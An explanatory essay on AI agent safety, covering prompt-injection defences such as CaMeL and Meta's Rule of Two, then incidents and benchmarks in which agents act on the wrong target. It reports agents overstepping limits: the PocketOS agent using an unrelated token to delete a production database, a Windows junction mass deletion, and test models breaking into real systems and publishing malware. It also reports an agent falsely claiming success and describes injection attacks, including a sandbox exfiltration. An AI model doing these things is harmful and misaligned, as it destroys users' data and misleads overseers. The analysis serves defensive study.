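In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published CaMeL, a design that applies the idea behind SQL's placeholder to assistants. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to keep outside text away from the model that can act and have a second model, which can't act, read it instead. The account below follows *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the design.

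Suppose an employee tells an AI assistant, "Pay the invoice that Harlow Lighting sent today." The email contains a 480-dollar invoice and a line that says Harlow has changed banks and gives someone else's account number.

The *privileged model* sees the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the email. From these alone it writes a short program:

```python
email = get_latest_email("Harlow Lighting")
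invoice = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the account and amount in: {email}",
    Invoice
)
send_money(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it with a label recording its source and who may read it. The privileged model still doesn't receive the email.

The second command passes the email to the *quarantined model*, which has no tools and must return its output in a fixed form, here an account and an amount. If the email also contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model might well accept the instruction, but it couldn't send anything, and its output goes to the interpreter rather than to the privileged model. The program was complete before the email was opened, and nothing in the email can add a step to it.

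The false account number is still a problem because it has the right format. The program will run as the privileged model wrote it, but with the attacker's value. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from. The account and the amount inherit the email's label, and so would anything the program calculated from them. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the shop's policy permits payments only to accounts from the shop's own supplier list, the interpreter blocks the payment.

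This technique, *information-flow tracking*, is decades older than language models. It checks where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If Harlow really had changed banks, the policy would still block the payment, and someone would have to confirm the new account. A better program would look up Harlow's account in the supplier list and take only the amount from the email. That payment would pass the shop's policy, but so would one with an inflated amount, unless the policy also covered amounts.

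CaMeL also doesn't protect text that goes straight to the user. If the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model leave out the contract deadline. A policy can't block the false summary because it needs no additional tool call.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Researchers usually measure this trade-off on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, team chat, travel booking and banking, and 629 cases that add a planted instruction to one of these tasks. The CaMeL paper reports that its design completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant with no defence.

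Other papers report that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61%). The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, so the 30% doesn't replace the original score. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which ran CaMeL with its policies on, also describes a "utility collapse".

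In the same reruns with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an assistant running on the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the two models protects the program, but the policies provide most of the protection for the values in it. Strict policies also block legitimate work.

Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data its plan depends on. It can easily write a program in advance for "Find Dana's order and refund the lamp", but not for "Do whatever Dana needs", because the right steps depend on an email it isn't allowed to read. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call and so take more time to write.

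One of AgentDojo's tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the reruns without policies, the privileged model solved this by writing a loop, with a branch for each tool, that would carry out any instruction in the file. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file. The original CaMeL paper discusses a similar case, a payment requested in a document, and excludes it from the attacks the design is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently developed systems failed on much the same few cases, and concludes that these cases show a limit of information-flow defences in general. That seems right to me for the file task, because if the user has told the assistant to obey a file, the origin of an instruction no longer shows whether the user wants it carried out.

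### Later versions of the design

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, which may be after an hour of other work. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of all the paths execution could take, marks which values come from untrusted sources, and tests rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

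AG means "at every step of every path". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data. CaMeLoT can detect that the Harlow program breaks this rule before the interpreter fetches the email, because the code already shows where both values will come from. It then describes the path that breaks the rule to the privileged model, which can try again, perhaps taking the account from the supplier list and the amount from the shop's own purchase order. The method has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

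Other work tries to recover the tasks that assistants fail to complete because of these defenses. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a system called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended assistant. SecureClaw lets the model choose each tool call after seeing the previous result, as an ordinary assistant does, but a small share of attacks still succeed.

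Assistants that operate a screen are harder to fit into the design because the planner can't know in advance what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the privileged model write a plan with many branches, and the assistant picks among them based on what appears. These plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, and roughly half their steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the task. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the assistant takes. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice may get the assistant to click it.

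CaMeL's protection can also fail when several assistants work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a coordinating assistant gets information about job applicants from a database assistant and passes a summary to a third assistant, which sends messages. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted but includes it in its request to the third assistant. The third assistant treats that whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads whatever an attacker planted in the database. In the test, the third assistant sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

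The remedy is to send the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels and keep the labels attached. On a multi-assistant version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each assistant and 0.0% with the new protocol. The protocol improves the average only slightly over separate CaMeLs, but it closes a gap that an attacker who knew the system could target. Assistants completed fewer tasks with the protocol, though the loss was smaller with more capable models.

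### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires rebuilding the assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that a developer can apply to an existing one. Within a session, an assistant that runs without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

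If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the assistant does. The rule resembles the "lethal trifecta", but the rule's last property also covers changes such as deleting a file or paying a bill.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages an inbox. The assistant reads messages from strangers, searches the owner's private mail and sends replies, so a planted instruction could make it forward private mail to an attacker. The developer can limit it to messages from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or with a person's approval. Any one of these limits stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from answering new correspondents overnight using what it finds in the owner's mail, which is much of the reason to want such an assistant.

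The shop's refund assistant falls under the same ban. It reads complaints from anyone, looks up customers' orders and moves money, so it can't refund Dana for her broken lamp while the staff are asleep. CaMeL could allow this because it checks each value separately. If the payment identifier and the price come from the shop's own records, a policy can allow the refund even though the complaint came from a stranger. The Rule of Two covers the whole session, so it is much easier to apply but also forbids some safe actions.

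A session's properties can change partway through. An assistant might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. But the developer has to be sure that the ability is gone. VentureBeat describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. The sandbox blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own, and a planted file made the assistant send confidential documents out through that address.

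Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. It doesn't address an assistant's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and it relies on people who may approve a request without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to be a poor fit for some popular uses, such as background work in which stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

David C recommends a stricter principle, which came out of an online discussion. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. An assistant reading Dana's email then couldn't issue refunds, because Dana can't. The principle is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler. According to The Record, the principle's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

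### Can the problem be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C wrote for the NCSC that it may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Seven months later, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, citing the 0% in the table above. These statements are about different things, so they contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

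OpenAI compares injection to scams and social engineering, which people have reduced but not eliminated. Attackers have an almost unlimited number of things to try against an assistant that can read any page and take almost any action, and OpenAI says this makes firm guarantees difficult. In the same post, OpenAI expects the real-world risk to keep falling, and very low rates in 2026 are consistent with that.

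The NCSC's claim concerns the model itself, which has no built-in separation of instructions from data. Better training doesn't create that separation, and a test in which every attack fails doesn't show that it exists. CaMeL is consistent with the claim, because it leaves the model as easy to fool as before and relies on the software around it for the guarantee. David C recommends such safeguards and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example.

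The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 comes from one product, tested in 129 browser environments with 10 attempts in each and auto mode on. With safeguards off, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 of those environments. Environments outside the sample could also be vulnerable with auto mode on. If 2.3% of all such environments were, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

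This is still a large improvement, and it may be enough for many uses. People still disagree about how much risk to accept, which depends on what the assistant can do. Anthropic wrote in 2025, when its lowest attack success rate in the browser was 1.4%, that even 1% was a meaningful risk. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. By that standard, the shop might let its assistant draft replies to strangers but not let it send money to an account number it found in an email.

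## Why does an assistant act on the wrong target?

Money can reach the wrong account without an attacker planting an account number. The assistant may simply pick the wrong one.

### The choices in a single call

Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to delete last week's customer export from *staging*, the copy of the system where the shop tries out changes. The live system that customers use is called *production*. The model writes this call:

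```json
{
  "name": "delete_export",
  "input": {
    "environment": "staging",
    "export_id": "ex_204",
    "include_backups": false
  }
}
```

To write the tool call, the model had to choose a tool, an environment, which export to delete and how much else to delete with it. The harness attaches the credential, though an agent that can run commands on a computer may choose the credential too. Any of these choices can be wrong even when the others are right.

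A model chooses a tool by its name and description, so it can confuse tools that resemble each other. A shop's assistant might have both `archive_export` and `delete_export`, or two connected services that each have a tool called `send_message`, one for writing to staff and one for writing to customers. An assistant that writes its own web requests can also invent an *endpoint*, the address for a particular operation on a service. The model has seen many services in training, so it can write an address that looks plausible but doesn't exist. The service usually returns an error and nothing changes. Calling a real endpoint that does something slightly different from what the assistant intended is more dangerous, because the call succeeds.

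An assistant can pick the wrong target by miscopying an identifier. If exports are identified by long random strings, an identifier with one wrong character will almost never match another export. If they are numbered consecutively, an assistant that writes 205 instead of 204 can delete the wrong one. The assistant can also copy an identifier correctly and still delete the wrong export, because "last week's export" may describe two files. An agent in Anthropic's incident log tried to cancel the wrong job because of this kind of ambiguity.

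The environment is often harder to identify than in this example. Many services give each object an identifier that is unique across the whole account, so a request can include it without specifying whether the object belongs to staging or production. The two environments may also share a resource, such as a storage disk. In either case, an agent working in staging can delete something customers depend on without ever typing the word "production". In a more extreme version of this error, an agent mistakes a real company for a fictional one.

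Finally, an operation can be too broad. The model may leave out a filter or use a wildcard that matches too many files. The service can also extend the operation to related data, for example by deleting a customer's orders when the model deletes the customer's record. The model can account for this only if the tool's description mentions it or the model already has information about how the service behaves.

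### How often models get the tool or the arguments wrong

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks, such as finding a misfiled document and deleting it. The models wrote their own requests to replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program compared the data before and after each run and failed the run if it found any change the task didn't call for.

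The researchers then analysed the errors in 3,955 runs. The models chose a wrong endpoint, meaning one that was nonexistent, outdated or unsuitable, in 10.3% of runs and gave at least one wrong argument in 43.3%. Error rates varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout chose a wrong endpoint in 35.0% of its runs and made an argument error in 80.9%, compared with 5.7% and 24.1% for DeepSeek V3.2.

These figures are much higher than the rate at which the models changed the wrong thing, because argument errors include missing fields and badly formatted values, which a service normally rejects. The count also includes runs in which the model noticed and corrected the mistake. The classification is somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash did it, and that model was one of the nine tested and had the lowest rate of endpoint errors. All nine are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current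 rates are probably lower.

Wrong endpoints were less common than wrong arguments but more serious, and no run with one passed. Documentation nearly eliminated them. Half of the analysed runs had the relevant service's documentation in context, and only 0.5% of those runs had a wrong endpoint. This implies a rate of about 20% in the other half.

One task was to organise research files in a Box "hub". Box opened an interface for hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of these models ended. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called collections, got empty replies and reported success anyway. With documentation, it used the correct endpoints and completed the task. Across all the models, documentation raised the score by 19.0 points on hub tasks but only 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Some wrong tool choices therefore come from gaps in the model's knowledge,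 which the developer can fill with documentation.

Adding documentation for every service may not help. With documentation for all four services in context, five of the nine models showed signs of doing worse on Linear, a project-management service, although Linear's documentation alone had made little difference. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text competes for the model's attention. They also found that, for eight of the nine models, runs scored higher when the model looked up a correct value and lower when it repeated a failed call unchanged. This correlation may not be causal, since harder tasks may lead to more repetition.

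### Paths that lead elsewhere

An agent with a command line refers to files by their paths, and the computer may interpret a path differently from what the model intended. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder called "old exports" and writes:

```bash
rm -r /srv/shop/old exports
```

Without quotation marks, the space separates two targets, so the command deletes `/srv/shop/old` and then a folder called `exports` in the agent's current directory.

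A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that the agent had gone outside the project and deleted their Documents folder (*Critical incident*, Cursor support forum). A staff member replied that one mistake with quotation marks in a long chain of commands can be enough to make a deletion target a different location. The two common Windows command-line programs treat brackets and parentheses in folder names inconsistently. Cursor protects files outside the project from its editing tools, but not from commands that the agent runs in the terminal.

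Even a correctly typed path can lead to the wrong place. On Windows, a *junction* looks like a folder but points to another location. If `C:\test\data` is a junction to `C:\live\data`, then `C:\test\data\prices.csv` is the same file as `C:\live\data\prices.csv`. To remove the test folder safely, a program has to delete the junction without deleting the files in `C:\live\data`. A program that treats the junction as an ordinary folder will empty it first, which deletes the live files.

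In September 2026, an AI coding agent deleted about 48,000 live working files in under two minutes from a project that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent had completed most of its repairs to the software and had begun to rebuild a testing environment when it followed junctions into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, so the owner couldn't recover the file history from there. Developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup.

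The agent in this case had a legitimate task and a reasonable idea of where to carry it out. A safeguard that only checked whether each path began with the test folder would probably have let the deletion through. To stop it, the safeguard would have had to resolve each path to its actual location before comparing it with the permitted folder.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

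The Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane hadn't asked it to delete anything.

To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS, without knowing that it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Unlike the shop's assistant, this agent could read files and run commands, so it could put a token into the request on its own.

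The agent then sent Railway a single request with this instruction:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The instruction doesn't indicate which environment it applies to. The volume held production data, and Railway deleted it immediately, apparently along with its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

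When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. This may well be correct, and it fits the request. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, when its context already included the damage and a demand to account for it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also cautions that such agents tend to produce text that appeases the user. The agent's account of its reasons is therefore weaker evidence than the request and the token, which show what it did.

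Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took about 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

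### Who was at fault?

Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's. Railway's API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, and its documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes the backups. Crane also wrote that Railway had no way to restrict what a token could do, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access.

Railway accepted some of this. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but the older endpoint the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that endpoint. It also kept separate off-site backups for disasters, which PocketOS couldn't see, and the endpoint had made the ordinary backups look unavailable as well.

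The two accounts conflict over the token. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Crane seems to have been wrong about what Railway offered but right that nothing warned PocketOS about this token.

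Cooper described the agent to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions, which puts much of the responsibility on the customer. Cursor's view of the incident is unclear. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway restored the data. In *Critical incident*, which concerns a different user's loss, Cursor's staff argued in their replies that the agent runs only commands the user has allowed, and that commands need confirmation by default. They also called destructive commands outside the project a known issue but gave no date for a fix.

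Crane had relied partly on written rules, and the agent later quoted one that forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. This rule doesn't literally cover a request to a hosting company, though a sensible reader would still have applied it. The gap shows the weakness of rules that a model has to interpret. Crane concluded that such rules are only advisory and that the systems carrying out the commands have to enforce the limits.

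That conclusion is convincing because the deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to web addresses, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo, whatever the agent had guessed. The agent was still at fault for using a credential meant for another purpose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. That would have exceeded its scope even if the volume had held only test data.

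### UnderspecBench

Incidents show that these errors happen but give little idea of how often. Ji and colleagues built UnderspecBench to measure what coding agents do when an instruction leaves out something they need to know. It covers 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The tasks include deleting an old branch, restarting a service and silencing an alert. Each family is a simplified version of a real operation, based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

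For each family, they wrote one fully specified instruction and then varied it along three axes:

- *Intent clarity* has four levels. The first states the action in full, and later levels remove context and add hints of a live system.
- *Target certainty* also has four levels, from a complete and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- *Blast radius* has two levels. The instruction places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people.

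This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The files, tools and correct action are the same within each family, so a difference in behaviour there comes from the wording.

The agents ran in isolated containers without having to ask for confirmation. They used real tools where possible and realistic imitations of larger services. After each run, a program compared the changes with a list of what should and shouldn't have changed. A run was a *safe success* if the agent performed the intended action and nothing else. It crossed a boundary if the agent acted on the wrong object, did more than necessary, or both.

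The agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The higher range appears in the paper's abstract as a share of runs, but the introduction makes clear that it covers only those in which the agent acted. The table below gives both figures for the five combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if it acted | Asked a question |
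|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly always acted, so it had the highest rate of safe success but also crossed boundaries most often. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first.

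These averages are a poor guide to everyday use. Only 2 of the 32 instructions in each family fully state both the action and the target, and most people are probably clearer than that most of the time. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models from 2025. The differences between the clearest and vaguest instructions are more informative. The next table shows them for all five combinations together, and its last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

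| What changed in the instruction | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

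A vague target did by far the most damage. The agents became somewhat less likely to act, but when they did act, they were nearly always wrong. Vague intent mattered less, because an agent can often work out what to do when the request clearly identifies the object.

Blast radius made almost no difference. Agents were about as likely to act, and about as likely to get it wrong, when the instruction placed the operation on a shared or production system as when it did not. This axis is a weaker test than the other two because it has only two levels, but the result was similar for all five combinations.

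The rate also varied with the kind of system. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task involved resources such as branches, build folders or stored files, in 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. The researchers treat the last figure as a trend more than a precise estimate. They attribute the difference to shared settings. An agent trying to silence one alert may edit a rule that also controls other alerts, whereas deleting a branch affects only that branch.

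### From a named branch to "the old one"

One of the task families involves deleting a temporary branch, a separate line of work in a Git project. The following example uses invented names and wording. The shop's project has three temporary branches on its server:

| Branch | Last change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `temp/invoice-test` | 3 weeks ago | The user has finished with it |
| `temp/invoice-import` | 2 days ago | A colleague is still working on it |
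| `temp/tax-2025` | 8 months ago | The accountant needs it for an audit |

The user wants to get rid of the first one. The clearest instruction is "Delete the remote branch temp/invoice-test", and the agent can carry it out with one command:

```bash
git push origin --delete temp/invoice-test
```

If the user writes "Delete the invoice test branch", the agent has to look at the list of branches, but only one name fits. If the user writes "Delete the stale invoice branch", two names fit, and the agent has to infer from the dates that the user probably means the one without recent changes. In this case, the inference happens to be correct.

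If the user says "Delete the old one", the same reasoning leads to the wrong branch. An agent that sorts by date will delete the oldest branch, `temp/tax-2025`, which holds the accountant's work. An agent that deletes everything starting with `temp/` removes the intended branch and two others, so it both acts on wrong targets and exceeds its scope. Searching longer wouldn't help, because the agent can find out which of the three branches the user means only by asking.

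Vagueness about the action is easier to resolve. If the user writes "Deal with temp/invoice-test, we're releasing today", the agent can check whether the branch still contains unfinished work, and if it doesn't, deletion is a reasonable guess. If the user added that the whole company relies on this repository, the correct command would stay the same, but a mistake would affect more people, so a careful agent would need more certainty before running it.

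### Is a vague instruction the user's fault?

A user who types "delete the old one" and switches off confirmation risks having the assistant delete the wrong branch. A new employee with the same instruction and nobody to ask might well make the same mistake. Naming the branch takes a few seconds, and Ji and colleagues call this the easiest precaution a user can take. In their results, agents that acted on a clearly named target hit a wrong one 9.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% when the target was described most vaguely.

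But the agents could end their turn with a question to the user. They were also better placed to notice that the phrase was ambiguous, because they could list all three old branches, while the user remembers only one and may not know there is anything to clarify.

How often an agent asked a question also depended heavily on the product, even when the users' wording was identical. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis, a plan or a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it, though they didn't test this. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 almost never asked in OpenCode.

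Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but they responded less consistently to vaguer intent. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent and 63.1% at the third, but only 49.6% at the vaguest. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about. A larger blast radius doesn't suggest a question either, since it makes the action more dangerous but leaves no information missing. A language model categorized the replies, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 85 of its classifications and found 7 unclear.

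An assistant that asks its user to confirm every detail saves them little time. UnderspecBench doesn't measure how much asking is worthwhile, because it treats a question as a run without an action and doesn't test whether the agent succeeds once it has an answer. The researchers list credit for good questions as a next step. Until there is better evidence, a sensible rule would be to ask when a quick search finds more than one match and a wrong choice would be hard to undo.

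Clearer instructions would also fail to prevent many errors. Even when the target had a complete and unique name, about a third of the runs in which the agent acted weren't safe successes, partly because the intended action was often still vague. Ji and colleagues count PocketOS as a case of underspecification because the instruction didn't confine the agent to staging. That is a very broad use of the term, since the agent was working on a staging task, nobody had mentioned deleting anything, and a user can't be expected to list everything an agent should leave alone.

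## How does an assistant mistake a live system for a simulation?

The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so it was wrong about which of two systems it had reached. An assistant can also be wrong about whether its actions have any consequences, mistaking a live service for a simulation or the reverse.

### How software marks a rehearsal

Software can mark its mode in the address of a service, in the credential, in a flag on a command, or nowhere that the assistant can see. PayPal runs its test service at an address that includes the word "sandbox", so anyone who reads the address learns the mode. Stripe uses one address for both modes and lets the secret key decide. Its test keys begin with `sk_test_` and its live keys with `sk_live_`. A developer at the lamp shop might try out refunds with this command:

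```bash
curl https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds \
  -u "$STRIPE_SECRET_KEY:" \
  -d charge=ch_7F2 \
  -d amount=12000
```

The computer fills in whatever key it has stored under the name `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`. On the developer's laptop that is probably a test key, and on the shop's server it is the live one. An agent that copies the command from a test script and runs it unchanged on the server is in live mode.

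Stripe reduces the danger by keeping test and live records apart. A live key doesn't give access to test payments, so the copied command would fail on the server. But an agent that reads the error as a wrong identifier may look up a live payment and retry the command with that payment's identifier, which would move real money.

Tools for managing servers often put the rehearsal in a separate command. Terraform, one of the most widely used, compares a written description of a company's servers with what exists and works out what to create, change or delete. Two of its commands look much alike:

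```bash
terraform plan -destroy
terraform destroy
```

`terraform plan -destroy` lists what Terraform would delete. `terraform apply -destroy` makes the same kind of list, waits for someone to type "yes", and then deletes everything on it. Adding `-auto-approve` skips the confirmation, and scripts often include it because nobody is there to answer. Terraform also skips the confirmation if an agent saves a plan to a file, reviews it and passes the file to `terraform apply`, because it treats a saved plan as approved. An agent that expected another chance to stop won't get one. If the agent doesn't save the plan, `apply` makes a new one, which may include deletions that the preview didn't show.

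A company's own scripts are less predictable. Suppose the shop has a script for clearing out old exports, and an agent tries it like this:

```bash
DRY_RUN=1 ./clean-exports.sh
```

An assistant that sets the variable `DRY_RUN` may believe that a script will only simulate its deletions. If the script checks for `DRYRUN` instead, or checks the variable before only one of two deletion steps, it deletes real files without a warning. The command line doesn't report an error when a variable is set that no program reads.

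The shop's refund assistant does not see the key or any other sign of the mode, so it can only infer the mode from the rest of its context.

### When the rehearsal looks real

Mistaking a test for the real thing does more damage when only some of the tools are in test mode. An assistant with a test payment key and a live order system would issue a refund that returns no money to the customer, then mark the real order as refunded. The next employee to check the order would have no reason to doubt the record.

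It is hard for an assistant to check whether a system is real, because the result of the check also arrives as text. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in exercises where another model invented every tool result, including the replies of familiar internet services. Most of the models wondered in a majority of runs whether the services were simulated, but every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that they were real than that they were simulated. In one run Claude Mythos 5 examined what appeared to be GitHub's security certificate, reasoned that no simulation could have a genuine one, and concluded that it had reached the real site. The certificate was only a description written by the other model. Opus 5 came closer to recognising the problem when it considered that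 the "ok" from such a check might be invented too.

Models also mistake live systems for simulations in ordinary work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported signs of this in its models in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

### Four exercises that reached the internet

The worst cases on record happened while AI developers and testers were measuring how well models can hack. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to strangers' systems during such tests. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. The same outside partner built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.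 The safeguards that block hacking in released products were off, as is usual in these tests.

Between them, the models broke into other organisations' systems, downloaded or deleted real users' data, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because its transcripts weren't in that set. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, chosen more broadly, and found nothing else as serious. Such events are therefore rare among all of Anthropic's test and training runs, but the searches don't measure how often they happen when a model has an impossible task and an open connection.

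The prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access contributed significantly to the mistake. A model that is told this and then loads a website has to conclude that either the prompt is wrong or the website is fake. In an exercise full of invented companies, it is reasonable to guess at first that the website is fake, but the model should drop that guess after a modest amount of contrary evidence. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that the network is simulated, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that each new sign of a real network is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, three of them bring the odds to 19 to 27, and six bring them to 19 to 729, or about a 2.5% chance of a simulation.

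### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet by its 30th action and then took more than 1,800 others. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, individually and without context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that a result came from a real system in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

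So the model could recognise the evidence in isolation but didn't do so in context. The context may have included something the isolated results left out, such as the prompt's statement that there was no internet, which would explain some of the gap. It doesn't explain why the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. By action 250 the rate had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence for a real network kept arriving.

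Compaction changed the answers again, evidently because a summary can keep a doubt or omit it. After the first compaction, acknowledgements fell to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published its package. After the second, they jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%.

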